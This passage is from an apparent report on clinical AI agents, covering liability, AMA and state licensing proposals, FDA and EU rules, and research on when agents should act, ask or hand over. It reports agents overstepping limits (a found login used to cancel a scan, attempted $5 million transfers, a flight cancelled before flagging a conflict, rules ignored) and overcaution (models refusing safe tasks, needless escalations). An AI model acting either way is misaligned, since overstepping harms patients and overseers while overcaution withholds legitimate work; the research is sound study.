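If an agent places the order itself (A3 on Liu and Liu's clinical scale), the doctor has received no advice to follow or ignore. The patient could still sue her, but would have to argue that she delegated the task or supervised the agent carelessly. The patient could also argue that the hospital chose the agent carelessly, set its limits too wide, or did not tell staff what it would do. Hospitals are usually liable for their employees' negligence, but software is not an employee, so a claim on this basis may fail if no human made a mistake.

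A claim against the developer would probably rest on product liability, the law on defective products. The patient might have to show that a safer design was feasible or that the warnings were inadequate. A language model's mistakes are hard to trace to a particular defect, and US courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product. However, one of the developer's common defences would be much weaker if there were no doctor between the product and the patient. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a manufacturer can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient.

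The table applies these general rules to the kinds of mismatch described earlier. Its entries are inferred from the rules, not taken from decided cases.

| What happened | Strongest claim is probably against |
|---|---|
| The doctor signed a draft order for the wrong side of the body | The doctor, who had the last chance to catch it |
| The agent sent a letter within its limits, but the doctor thought it was a draft | The hospital, if it set those limits and did not explain them |
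| The agent used a login it found to cancel another department's scan | The developer, and the hospital if it left the login within reach |
| The agent prepared no order, but the doctor thought it had | The doctor if she knew how the agent worked, otherwise the hospital |

Contracts can also change who pays. Under an indemnification clause, one party agrees to cover the other's losses from legal claims. If a clinic has indemnified an agent's developer and a patient wins a case against the developer, the clinic would pay.

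### What the American Medical Association wants

In August 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, published *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026). It lists five enduring responsibilities of physicians: preserving trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgement, leading changes in medical practice, overseeing the responsible use of technology, and advancing the profession. The AMA accepts that technology will take over some tasks, but it expects patients to keep relying on physicians for accountability, which it believes technology alone cannot provide. The framework does not specify which actions need a physician's approval.

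The AMA addressed agents more directly in October. Under its governance framework, an agent may carry out clinical functions only if evidence supports it and it continues to perform well. The framework applies this principle through four questions about which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for its actions, according to Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*. The AMA intends the questions to guide decisions on liability and licensure, as Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*.

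Requiring an agent to earn its authority is more flexible than requiring a doctor to approve everything, since enough evidence could in theory justify letting the agent act without approval. The amount of evidence required matters a great deal. Utah's agreement with Doctronic, for example, sets the threshold at 250 patients.

Later that month, the AMA published a separate framework on liability. It divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and targets the indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the AMA went further in November, calling for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients.

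There is some tension between promising patients that physicians are accountable and asking legislators to limit physicians' liability. The two positions are compatible if the protection covers only faults that a careful doctor could not have detected, but they conflict if it also covers a doctor who signs an order without reading it. Protection that broad would give doctors less reason to check, and it could leave an injured patient with nobody to sue unless the developer or hospital became liable instead.

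*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) describes a more basic objection to the AMA's emphasis on physicians. In a *JAMA* opinion piece, Zeke Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and his co-authors argue that AI working alone will probably be better than doctors at some cognitive tasks by 2030, and that keeping humans in the loop may make outcomes worse. The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, replied that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. This is true, but it does not address whether AI would do better alone at those tasks. If it does at even a few of them, a liability rule that pushes doctors to approve every case would harm patients in those cases.

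### Licensing the service instead

The Cicero Institute, the think tank that defended Utah's pilot, wants states to license medical services provided by AI. *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), its draft legislation for state lawmakers to adapt, would create a new type of healthcare provider with its own licence. The company that operates the AI, not the software, would hold the licence, so an injured patient would have a company to sue. The company would need insurance equivalent to malpractice cover, and the state could suspend or revoke its licence.

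Each licence would carry an autonomy label from L0 to L3. L0 is a voluntary licence for AI that does not need one, such as a system that only supplies information. L1 is for AI that advises on critical or urgent conditions. L2 is for AI that carries out clinical actions under a human provider who can intervene. L3 is for AI that diagnoses, treats or prescribes without human supervision of each case. Services at L2 and L3 could order tests and prescribe drugs other than controlled substances.

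New licences would normally be provisional for at least two years. During that time, the state could limit the number of patients or require physicians to review a set number of cases, as Utah did. A company would get a full licence if its performance met human benchmarks, and a company with an L2 licence could use similar evidence to apply for L3.

The Cicero Institute argues that shortages of doctors already harm patients, and that people will use AI for medical problems whether or not states allow it. Licensing would at least bring the AI under supervision and make someone responsible for it. This argument is serious, particularly when a patient's alternative is an unregulated app. Owens notes that liability for AI errors remains largely unaddressed, so a law that named a responsible company would help in that respect.

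However, the act would limit damages for pain and suffering and other non-economic harm during the provisional period, when the evidence of safety is weakest. Companies would have to keep a record of each version of their system for two years so that the state could reconstruct the system's decisions. But the record need not cover components the company cannot access, such as another firm's language model, even though that model makes the decisions in many agents.

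The AMA wants evidence before an agent gets clinical authority. The Cicero Institute's act would require evidence for a full licence, but it would also make the state justify restrictions. A general rule that materially narrowed what licensed AI could do would need a two-thirds vote of an advisory board and substantial evidence of a risk to patients. If the state missed its deadline for deciding on an application, the company would receive a temporary licence after swearing that it met the minimum requirements.

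Bills in Iowa and Idaho reflect this approach. The Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766* would put a "board of autonomous medical practice" in charge of the new providers. Iowa Public Radio (2026) reported in March that the Cicero Institute's lobbyist was the only speaker in favour of the bill. Dennis Tibben, a lobbyist for a group of independent physicians, objected, saying that a trained human should act as a safety check while the models are so new.

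*Who can be licensed as a physician?* explains the policy the AMA adopted in November that AI cannot be licensed as a physician. This only partly answers the Cicero Institute, whose draft creates a separate kind of provider and does not call it a physician. The practical dispute is over what the new provider could do without a physician.

Some academics support licensing modelled more closely on medical training. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes a proposal in which AI would pass board examinations and then complete a supervised "residency" at approved centres. Its licence would specify which services it could provide, to which patients, and with how much autonomy. A doctor could look up what the system is allowed to do, though she would still need to know how her hospital had set it up.

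### What regulators require

The FDA regulates software as a medical device according to its intended use. Federal law exempts some decision-support software if it is meant for professionals who can independently review the basis for each recommendation. The exemption therefore depends partly on what the doctor is supposed to do, and an agent that treats patients without a doctor's review would not qualify. State licensing would not exempt it either. The law firm Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* (2025) notes that federal device law may apply to medical AI regardless of state legislation.

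The FDA has not yet decided how to assess generative AI that behaves more like a clinician than a test. In a discussion paper published in August 2026, the agency considered evaluating such devices similarly to how physicians are evaluated, according to Owens.

In June 2026, UpDoc (2026) announced FDA clearance for what it called the first clinical AI platform built for "real-time patient care delivery and intelligent care coordination". A doctor could take that to mean that the platform may change a patient's treatment, or only that it may collect information between visits. The intended use that the FDA cleared, not the announcement, determines which reading is right. Clearance would not necessarily protect the company from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred many state-law claims over devices that had passed premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding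 review, but makers of devices cleared by the quicker route have much less protection.

The FDA's approach may face a more ambitious test in ADVOCATE, a programme of the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds high-risk medical research for the US government. The programme aims to produce an FDA-authorised agent that helps manage cardiovascular disease, and a second AI system to supervise it. If that works, software would take over some of the checking from doctors, and a patient harmed by a mistake that both systems missed might be able to sue both developers.

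The European Union's AI Act regulates oversight more explicitly. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action, so an agent at A3 could comply if someone could monitor and stop it.

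The original law set a start date of 2 August 2027 for AI in medical devices that need outside certification, but EU lawmakers moved in 2026 to postpone it to 2 August 2028. The EU's revised product liability directive explicitly covers software and applies much sooner, to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Patients seeking compensation under it will generally have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless.

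### Should liability follow autonomy?

One proposal is to base liability on how much autonomy the agent has. The doctor would be liable for most mistakes when the AI only advises, and the developer or the hospital would be liable for more of them as the agent does more alone. The reasoning is that people should pay for harm they could have prevented, and a doctor can reject advice but has no chance to stop an order she never sees. Developers would also have a financial reason not to give an agent more autonomy than its performance justifies.

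The weakness of this proposal is clearest at A2, where the doctor has formal control but may have little real control. Suppose an agent drafts 10,000 orders a year, 100 of which contain a harmful error, and a doctor would catch 90 of these with two minutes per draft but only 40 with twenty seconds. If the hospital allows only twenty seconds, 60 errors reach patients instead of 10, and the extra 50 are due to the hospital's timetable. A rule based only on the level of autonomy would still hold the doctor responsible for all 60, making her the liability sink that Lawton and colleagues describe.

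A further objection is that people disagree about how autonomous a given agent is, and experts do not agree on what "agentic" means. For example, an agent might work under a written protocol and release each drafted order after a day unless a doctor cancels it. This agent is at A3 on Liu and Liu's scale, but it could count as "supervised" under the Cicero Institute's draft, because a doctor can intervene. It would probably be "directive" under Utah's draft law. A jury that heard the word "supervised" might picture a doctor checking each order and blame her for not having done so.

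Companies would have an incentive to exploit this ambiguity. A vendor could advertise an agent as autonomous but describe it as decision support in the contract to limit its liability.

A court could avoid much of the dispute by looking at the particular action instead of the product's label, and asking who authorised it, who was able to stop it, and what that person had been told about the agent. The vendor should be responsible if it promised that the agent would always ask first and the agent didn't, and the hospital should be responsible if it switched off the approval step without telling staff. A doctor who knew the agent was waiting for her signature and forgot about it would have a much weaker excuse.

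But such an inquiry takes place after the harm, and it may be slow and expensive. Doctors, patients and insurers would like to know in advance who will pay. A fixed rule that the licensed company pays whenever its agent acts alone would be more predictable, although the company would sometimes pay for the hospital's mistakes. Either approach would be fairer to the GP whose patient skipped the blood test than holding her responsible for a renewal she did not know about.

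## When should an agent act, ask or hand over the case?

An agent should ask before acting when the harm a question would prevent, on average, outweighs the time it would take from people. It should hand over the case when it needs more from a person than an answer. Both principles depend on quantities that agents and hospitals may estimate badly.

The idea of weighing the downsides of acting against those of asking is older than language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft research system that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to see their calendar or make an appointment. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in a draft appointment, whichever had the highest expected value.

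Suppose an unwanted appointment window causes the user 1 unit of annoyance and a wanted one saves 3 units of effort. Acting is then better than doing nothing if there is more than a 25% chance that the user wants the appointment. If the user is concentrating on something else and an unwanted window causes 9 units of annoyance, the threshold rises to 75%. Asking is less annoying than an unwanted action but less useful than a wanted one, so it tends to be best at intermediate probabilities.

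Horvitz also recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly when the system is uncertain. If LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it showed the user the most likely week instead of guessing the day. A clinical agent could similarly prepare an order without sending it.

### A rule for acting or asking

LookOut's main uncertainty was about what the user wanted. A clinical agent may know what the doctor wants and still make a mistake, or do the job correctly and still surprise her. The rule below covers both mistakes and surprises. It is a simplified, untested illustration, and its costs could be in dollars or any other shared unit.

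| Symbol | Meaning | Drug order | Booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the action is right | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| L | Loss if it is wrong | 5,000 | 50 |
| d | Chance that a reviewer catches the error | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| c | Cost of asking | 10 | 10 |
| q | Chance that the user did not expect the agent to act | 0 | 0 at first, then 0.3 |
| S | Cost of that surprise | 100 | 100 |

If the agent acts, the expected cost is (1 − p)L + qS. If it asks, nobody is surprised, but the question takes time and the reviewer misses some errors, so the expected cost is c + (1 − p)(1 − d)L. Asking is therefore cheaper when

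c < (1 − p)dL + qS

For the drug order, the right-hand side is 0.02 × 0.6 × 5,000 = 60. This is more than the cost of a question, which is 10, so the agent should ask. For the booking, the right-hand side is only 0.6, so the agent should act.

Now suppose there is a 30% chance (q = 0.3) that the clinician did not expect the agent to book anything, perhaps because she had meant to phone the patient first. The surprise adds 0.3 × 100 = 30 to the expected cost of acting, so the agent should ask about the booking too. If the clinic then explains to its staff which appointments the agent books, and q falls to 5%, the total drops to 5.6 and the agent should again act without asking, even though its accuracy has not changed. Correcting what staff expect can therefore make a question unnecessary, and the explanation takes much less effort than asking about every booking.

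But even with an explanation, the agent should still ask about the drug order, because the risk of error alone justifies a question. Explanation may not remove all the discomfort either, since Pochampally and colleagues found that a user can still want to review an email they told the agent to send.

The rule also gives an odd result when reviewers are careless. If the reviewer catches only 5% of errors, asking about the drug order prevents an expected loss of 5, which is less than the loss from asking the question. Acting alone still has an expected loss of 100, so the result doesn't justify letting the agent order drugs by itself. The clinic should improve the review or have a person write the order.

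### Confidence as a trigger

A simpler rule, that the agent asks whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level such as 90%, could not make the agent in the example ask about only one of the drug order and the booking, because it is equally confident about both. People seem to take the stakes into account. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that they ask clarifying questions when their best available action risks a substantial loss compared with what they could achieve with full information, and tests this for both answers and physical actions.

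*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a similar method. Before asking a question, the agent considers the possible answers, estimates how much each would improve its final decision, and asks only if the average improvement outweighs the burden of asking. The tasks included guessing an animal, diagnosing one of 15 medical conditions, choosing flights and shopping. A correct diagnosis counted ten times as much as a correct animal guess. The method needed no tuning, and it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. However, the researchers had set the value of each outcome in advance. A hospital would have to decide how many minutes of a doctor's time it would give up to prevent one wrong dose.

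A single confidence score also mixes different kinds of doubt. An agent that is unsure which of ten clinics is most convenient could search for the answer, but if it is unsure whether the doctor meant the left knee or the right, only the doctor can tell it. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had five models rate their confidence in the next action separately from their doubt about the request. Half of the test tasks lacked an important detail. On simulated household tasks, the separate ratings raised the models' average F1 score by 73% compared with a single rating. F1 is higher when an agent asks about missing details and lower when it asks although nothing is missing. The method still relies on the model's own estimates, and Matsnev notes that agents tend to be overconfident.

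### When the agent misjudges its chances

An overconfident agent can apply the rule and still act when it should ask. If it believes that its drug order is 99.9% likely to be right, it will estimate the benefit of asking at 3 instead of 60, and place the order without asking.

Recent models still often guess when they do not know. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a "hallucination rate" of 51% at maximum effort, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This means that on the questions Astra did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 51% of the time and declined to answer the rest. Artificial Analysis explains that its main index does not penalize declining and that a score of zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. A guess therefore improves the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. A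 high hallucination rate suggests, but does not prove, that a model overestimates its chances of being right, because even a well-judged guess is sometimes wrong. The test covers only factual knowledge, not actions.

An agent can also misjudge its chances because a tool leaves out information. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks such as cancelling the flight reservation for "Sophia Silva" when two reservations matched the name. The researchers varied what the search showed.

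| What the search showed | 36 earlier agents acted in | Three newer models acted in |
|---|---|---|
| Both reservations | 20% of runs | 0% |
| One reservation and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| One reservation and no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |

The newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, looked up the second reservation whenever the search mentioned it. When the search didn't mention it, nothing indicated that their confidence should be lower, although the chance of cancelling the right reservation was only about half.

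The same problem appeared in a simulated shop after Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode. When the search returned the wrong customer first, 13 earlier agents changed that customer's account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. The researchers then made the search return no account until the user gave a matching street address. This prevented every such error, and the earlier agents completed about as many tasks as they had with only one customer. Hospitals also have patients who share a name, and asking for a date of birth is a much better safeguard than asking an agent how sure it is.

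Agents sometimes go ahead even after seeing a warning sign. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In one version of each task, the agent should act. The other version has a single change, such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence, that means the agent should refuse or ask. On average, the models correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks where they should act, but only 59.1% of those where they should refuse or ask. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both versions right in 59.5% of pairs. When the problem appeared during the work, 74% of the failures happened after the agent had seen the warning sign.

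These models did not seem to take the size of the loss into account either. They held back correctly on 58.5% of tasks that would change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and on 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. Three of them tried to transfer $5 million, and only the low balance in the simulated account stopped them. Newer models may do better, but a hospital should test that before letting an agent decide when to ask.

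### Repeated errors and fixed duties

The rule applies to one action at a time, which is misleading if the agent repeats the same mistake. Suppose it makes 1,000 bookings, each with a 2% chance of error. If the errors are independent, about 20 bookings will be wrong, and the clinic can fix them as they come up. If all the bookings depend on one assumption, such as which time zone the calendar uses, there is a 98% chance that every booking is right and a 2% chance that all 1,000 are wrong. The average loss is the same, but in the second case 1,000 patients could arrive at the wrong time.

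In that situation, asking about the first booking is worth far more than asking about any later one. It protects all 1,000 bookings, so its expected benefit is 0.02 × 0.6 × 50 × 1,000 = 600, compared with a cost of 10. An agent that rightly makes routine bookings alone should therefore still ask when it meets a new type of case or its software changes.

The reviewer's errors can also be related to the agent's. Both may draw the wrong conclusion from a misleading record, as happened with some of the difficult diagnoses in the Spanish trial described earlier. A hospital should therefore estimate d from mistakes the agent has made, not from obvious errors planted to test whether staff are paying attention.

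Even with accurate estimates, the rule lets enough saved time outweigh any harm, and some duties should not be outweighed in this way. If a patient would almost certainly agree to an operation, the rule could favour going ahead without asking, which would be wrong even if the patient would have said yes. Chung, Xu and Pollack (2026), in *Rethinking Health Agents*, write that people expect licensed clinicians and patients to keep final authority over decisions. Zhao and colleagues also propose a fixed standard. Before acting, an agent must check each assumption the action depends on or have the user settle it, however unlikely a problem seems. The only exception is an action that the user can still undo after the agent has disclosed the doubt.

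A hospital could reasonably put such duties first and use the cost rule for everything else. But each duty that requires a person's approval adds questions, and people who face too many questions stop reading them. Zhao and colleagues' standard adds fewer questions, because an agent can often meet it by looking something up.

### Asking at the right time

An agent can ask a good question too late for the answer to help. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a detail from an agent's instructions and supplied it at a fixed point during the work. They ran more than 6,000 trials on 84 versions of tasks in office work, coding and general tool use. The table shows the chance that at least one of three attempts at a tool-use task succeeded.

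| When the agent got the missing detail | What the result should be | Which data to use |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

An agent that misunderstands the goal soon starts building the wrong thing, so a correction loses most of its value within the first third of the work. Information about which data to use stays useful for longer, but it seems to do more harm than good when it arrives 90% of the way through. Gulati and colleagues' coding results contradict their conclusion that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. When the missing detail was a rule the code had to follow, the success rate was 0.68 if the agent received it at 90%, and 0.56 if it never did. Some of the groups were also very small.

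In another 300 sessions, the agents could choose when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have replaced all three, but the results suggest that a hospital should record when an agent asks questions as well as how many it asks.

Whether a question is worth asking also depends on what else is waiting for the same person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one human. Each agent can search for a missing detail, ask about it, or continue with work that does not depend on it. Searching becomes less worthwhile with each failure. If there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it when it is there, the first search has a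 30% chance of success. After three failures, the next has only an 8% chance.

An agent with plenty of other work may do better by asking sooner, because the person can answer while it continues. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks each, a policy that coordinated the agents' questions cut total costs by an average of 18–31% compared with three common rules for when to ask. In the model, human answers are always correct, but a nurse with a long queue of questions would probably answer less carefully, which would make coordination even more valuable.

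Long tasks need checks along the way even if each step is reliable. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time has only about a 55% chance of completing 30 steps without an error (0.98³⁰). *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) extends Horvitz's approach from single decisions to sequences like this. Its model sets checkpoints by comparing the time a check takes with the time needed to find and correct an error later and redo the steps that followed.

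In a test of a model for scheduling checks, 48 people supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. The model assumes that the agent can redo any step. A clinical agent often can't, so an irreversible step has to be checked before the agent takes it, even if a later check would save more time.

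### When to hand over

A question is enough if a person can quickly supply what is missing, such as a date, a choice or permission. Handing over is better if the agent could not use the answer properly, or if the case needs judgement at every step. Handing over can also have a lower expected cost when mistakes are serious. In the drug example, asking has an expected cost of 10 + 0.02 × 0.4 × 5,000 = 50. If a pharmacist could write the order from scratch at a cost of 30 and would make a harmful error once in 500 orders, handing over would have an expected cost of 30 + 0.002 × 5,000 = 40. If the agent were right 99.5% of the time, the expected cost of asking would fall to 20, and asking would be better.

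Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, suggest that an agent's response should depend on what it lacks. If it lacks a required detail, it should ask only for that detail. If it cannot confirm a fact, such as whether an earlier booking went through, it should make one limited check, then hand over the case if it is still unsure. If it lacks authority for a consequential step, it should name the exact action and ask for approval, or hand over the decision.

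Telling an agent to be careful can stop it from completing safe tasks. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested seven models on 120 hazardous scenarios and 24 safe ones. In the safe ones, the user had already given the necessary details and permission. With no special instructions, GPT-4o stopped in 53.3% of the hazardous scenarios and completed 79.2% of the safe ones. When told to pause if something was missing, it stopped in 83.3% of the hazardous scenarios but completed only one of the 24 safe ones. With a separate program that checked each action before it took effect, the stopping rate was 90.0% and the completion rate was 91.7%. But the program looked for the same three kinds of gap that the researchers had built into the scenarios, so it would probably do worse in a real hospital.

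Too many handovers also waste time, and in Utah physicians considered almost a third of the prescription agent's escalations too cautious. But a late handover can be worse than an unnecessary one, because the person takes over with less time and fewer options. Suppose a patient must see a specialist within 14 days. The clinic needs five days' notice, the nurse checks her list of handed-over cases every two days, and she needs a day to make the arrangements. Together these can take eight days, so the agent should hand over the case by day 6 if it has not found an appointment. If it keeps trying until day 12, the nurse will have too little time to arrange one.

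The nurse also needs to know what has happened. Chung and colleagues use a framework from aviation research in which people need to notice the relevant facts, understand what they mean and anticipate what will happen next. A message that reads "Unable to complete referral" gives her almost none of this. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian say the agent should report what it tried, what it could not resolve and what the person now has to decide. For the referral, the agent would list the clinics it contacted, why each refused and the date by which the patient must be seen.

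Once an agent has used up an option, even a complete report cannot restore it. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, seven models cancelled a traveller's flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. An agent that moves a patient's scan should secure the new appointment before it gives up the old one, and hand over the case while the patient still has an appointment.

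## How should permission be set, shown and widened?

An organisation should decide, for each action, whether an agent may take it without asking. It should show that decision to the people who work with the agent, and widen the permission only when evidence from its own workplace supports the change. Hospitals have little established guidance on this. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* finds that existing frameworks do not clearly define how human oversight should change as autonomy grows, or how much review is still meaningful. Several groups published proposals for such guidance in 2026, but these are mostly untested. Two experiments with members of the public tested related ideas, with mixed results.

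### Writing the permission down

Nurses and pharmacists have a scope of practice, which sets out what they may do and under what conditions. Liu and Liu want hospitals to write a similar "automation scope of practice" for agents, recording which actions an agent may take and under what operating conditions.

*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Pan, Liu and Liu, 2026) explains how to build a tiered system in four steps. The hospital first divides a workflow into separate tasks. It then gives each task a provisional tier, based on clinical risk, how easily someone can check the output, how urgent the task is and how much it depends on a physician's judgement. Next, it looks for reasons to require stricter review, such as irreversible harm, conflicting information or a known risk of bias against some patients. Finally, it decides who may act on the output, who must supervise and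 when a case needs a second opinion.

Work on test results could fall into all four of their tiers. Summarising earlier results is assistive work, which a clinician checks for errors and omissions. Warning that a dose may be too high for a patient's kidneys is supervised analysis, which a clinician must explicitly accept before anyone acts on it. Scheduling follow-up under a fixed protocol may go ahead without prior approval, but the physician makes the final diagnosis. A single permission to "handle test results" would be too wide for some of these tasks or too narrow for others.

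Pan and colleagues would also move a task to a stricter tier if the patient is unstable, the data are incomplete or a mistake would be hard to reverse. This is sensible, but it makes the agent harder to predict, because the agent may schedule one patient's follow-up and leave the next patient's to a nurse. The written exceptions should therefore be simple enough for the nurse to apply herself.

Permission should also expire. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends that each authorisation name an accountable owner and be reviewed at fixed intervals and after any major change to the system, its vendor or its patients. Someone outside the team that deployed the agent should also be able to trigger a review. Without these rules, permission granted to one version of the software could carry over to the next without anyone noticing.

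### The evidence behind it

Liu and Liu's second instrument is the autonomy safety case. Engineers use safety cases to argue, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The autonomy safety case ties an agent's authority to evidence from the place where it works, and states the remaining risks.

Suppose a clinic wants its agent to book repeat blood tests without approval. The clinic could support a claim that the bookings are reliable with its own record of how often staff had to correct the agent's drafts. Another hospital's results would be weaker evidence, because its patients, contact details and booking rules differ. A remaining risk might be that patients with outdated phone numbers never hear about their bookings.

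*Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (Liu and Liu, 2026), by the same researchers, describes a more detailed safety case for agents that follow a patient over time. The safety case covers what the agent may do and when its permission must narrow, what it has done and left unfinished, who supervises it and can take over, and how the hospital will keep collecting evidence after launch.

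The supervision an agent needs is easy to underestimate. If an agent hands over 60 cases a day and the nurses have time for 40, the backlog grows by 20 cases a day. Liu and Liu would have the hospital narrow the agent's job or strengthen supervision rather than silence the safety warnings that trigger the handovers.

In their article on physical care, Liu and Liu argue that competence is necessary, but that permission should also depend on whether people could recover from a plausible failure. By that reasoning, a clinic might let an agent book blood tests but not send cancer results, even if its mistakes were equally rare in both tasks, because staff can undo only the bookings.

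### When permission should narrow

Liu and Liu propose withholding, downgrading or suspending an action when the conditions that supported it no longer hold. For example, a clinic might withhold a single booking if the agent cannot tell which of two patients a result belongs to. If staff had to correct too many bookings, the clinic might downgrade all bookings from A3 to A2, so that each one waits for approval. It might suspend bookings while the laboratory's data feed is down.

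Their paper on long-running agents describes a harder case. A patient taking warfarin, a blood thinner that requires regular blood tests, is travelling when a test is due. The agent postpones the test, continues the authorised dose, reports that the last result was in range and closes the task. Each step may be acceptable, but if closing the task removes the only reminder, the patient could go on taking warfarin without anyone arranging the test.

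Liu and Liu would prevent this with a monitoring program outside the agent's control. It keeps the test on a list, with a deadline and a responsible person, until someone has reviewed a result for the right patient. If the deadline is near and nobody has confirmed arrangements for the test, the program narrows the agent's permission. The agent can still contact the patient and make recommendations, but it cannot postpone the test again or change the dose. The case then goes to the anticoagulation service, or to a backup service if nobody there accepts it.

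The agent cannot change these limits, so they would hold even if it were overconfident, unlike the written rules that failed to stop PocketOS's agent. Even when the figures improve, permission returns only if a clinician restores it, for a defined set of actions and a defined period.

A hospital can also set triggers for pausing or revalidating the whole agent. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a guide for academic medical centres, suggests pausing an agent that handles messages if an unusual share of them go to an unusual destination. It recommends deciding in advance who may pause and restart the agent, how staff will do the work in the meantime and how often to test the pause switch. *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI* adds that ethical reviewers should specify which changes, such as software updates, require the agent to be revalidated.

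Narrowing an agent's permission can also create a mismatch. If on Tuesday a clinic restricts its agent to drafting bookings, and a doctor learns of it on Friday, she may have three days of unsigned drafts that she thought were appointments. The people who relied on the old permission need to hear about the change when it happens. Liu and Liu's rule for handovers is useful here. They consider a handover complete only when the receiving clinician understands the case and accepts responsibility for it, because someone can acknowledge an alert without doing either.

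### Should an agent earn more autonomy?

*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes staged autonomy, in which an AI system gains authority only as evidence accumulates. At the first level, it alerts people to possible problems. At the second, it makes recommendations and helps prepare messages, and humans review everything it produces. At the third, it may act in a few clearly defined situations under continued supervision.

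Before each step, Zabolotnii and colleagues would ask what evidence is enough for the next level of action. They suggest measuring how often reviewers change the system's output, how long review takes, how well the system's confidence matches its accuracy and how often it stays within its permission. However, they do not say what score would be good enough at each level, and they have not tested the framework. Bruce reported that the American Medical Association also wants evidence before agents are given clinical authority.

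The missing thresholds matter because a small number of cases can't rule out a low error rate. Utah's pilot also widens permission in stages, but its first stage ends after 250 patients. Even if 250 renewals produced no errors, the true error rate could still be 1.2%. A hospital that wanted to rule out a rate above 0.1% would need about 3,000 renewals without an error.

Zhuang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From digital servitude to AI residents*, focus less on increasing autonomy. Their "AI Resident" would prepare low-risk, routine work for a clinician to review, with links to the information it used. The aim is to free some of the attention clinicians lose to repetitive digital tasks. At high-risk steps, the system would make the clinician slow down and think. For instance, it might ask her to enter a dose herself instead of confirming one it had filled in.

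The name could create false expectations, since human residents gain independence as they train. The proposal also calls for "human-on-the-loop" supervision, a term that *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* uses for reviewing a log after the agent has acted. A hospital that adopted the idea would have to tell staff whether the agent acts before or after they review its work.

The choice between the two proposals depends largely on how well review works. An AI Resident saves little time if its work takes almost as long to check as to do, and it offers little protection if nobody reads that work. Staged autonomy could save more time, but it also relies on reviewers for its evidence. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* warns that reviewers who almost never overrule an agent may have stopped checking its work.

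A clinic can also use both approaches for different actions. Staged autonomy suits frequent, reversible actions such as booking, where the clinic can collect a lot of evidence at little risk. For a message about a serious diagnosis, the AI Resident's arrangement could reasonably be permanent.

### What the user needs to see

A record in a committee's files does not change what nurses expect on the ward. One nurse who spoke to Mache and colleagues was happy to let a system coordinate the next steps but still wanted to know what it had done. Users also need to see the agent's plan before it acts, the current state of the work and what will happen next, and to be able to stop the agent or undo what it has done.

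In the lung nodule example, the notice read only "Follow-up CT, six months." The doctor would not have mistaken it for a draft if it had read "Booked for 4 June, letter sent, cancel here", and she would have known that she still had to write an order if it had read "Recommendation only, no order exists".

| Control | Mismatch it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow access rights | The agent does more than expected | The agent can still surprise people with the access it needs |
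| Preview of the plan | Either kind, before the agent acts | The user may not notice what is wrong or missing |
| Status label, such as "draft" or "sent" | Either kind | It misleads people if it is out of date |
| Reversible actions, such as a delay before sending | The agent does more than expected | Someone has to notice in time |
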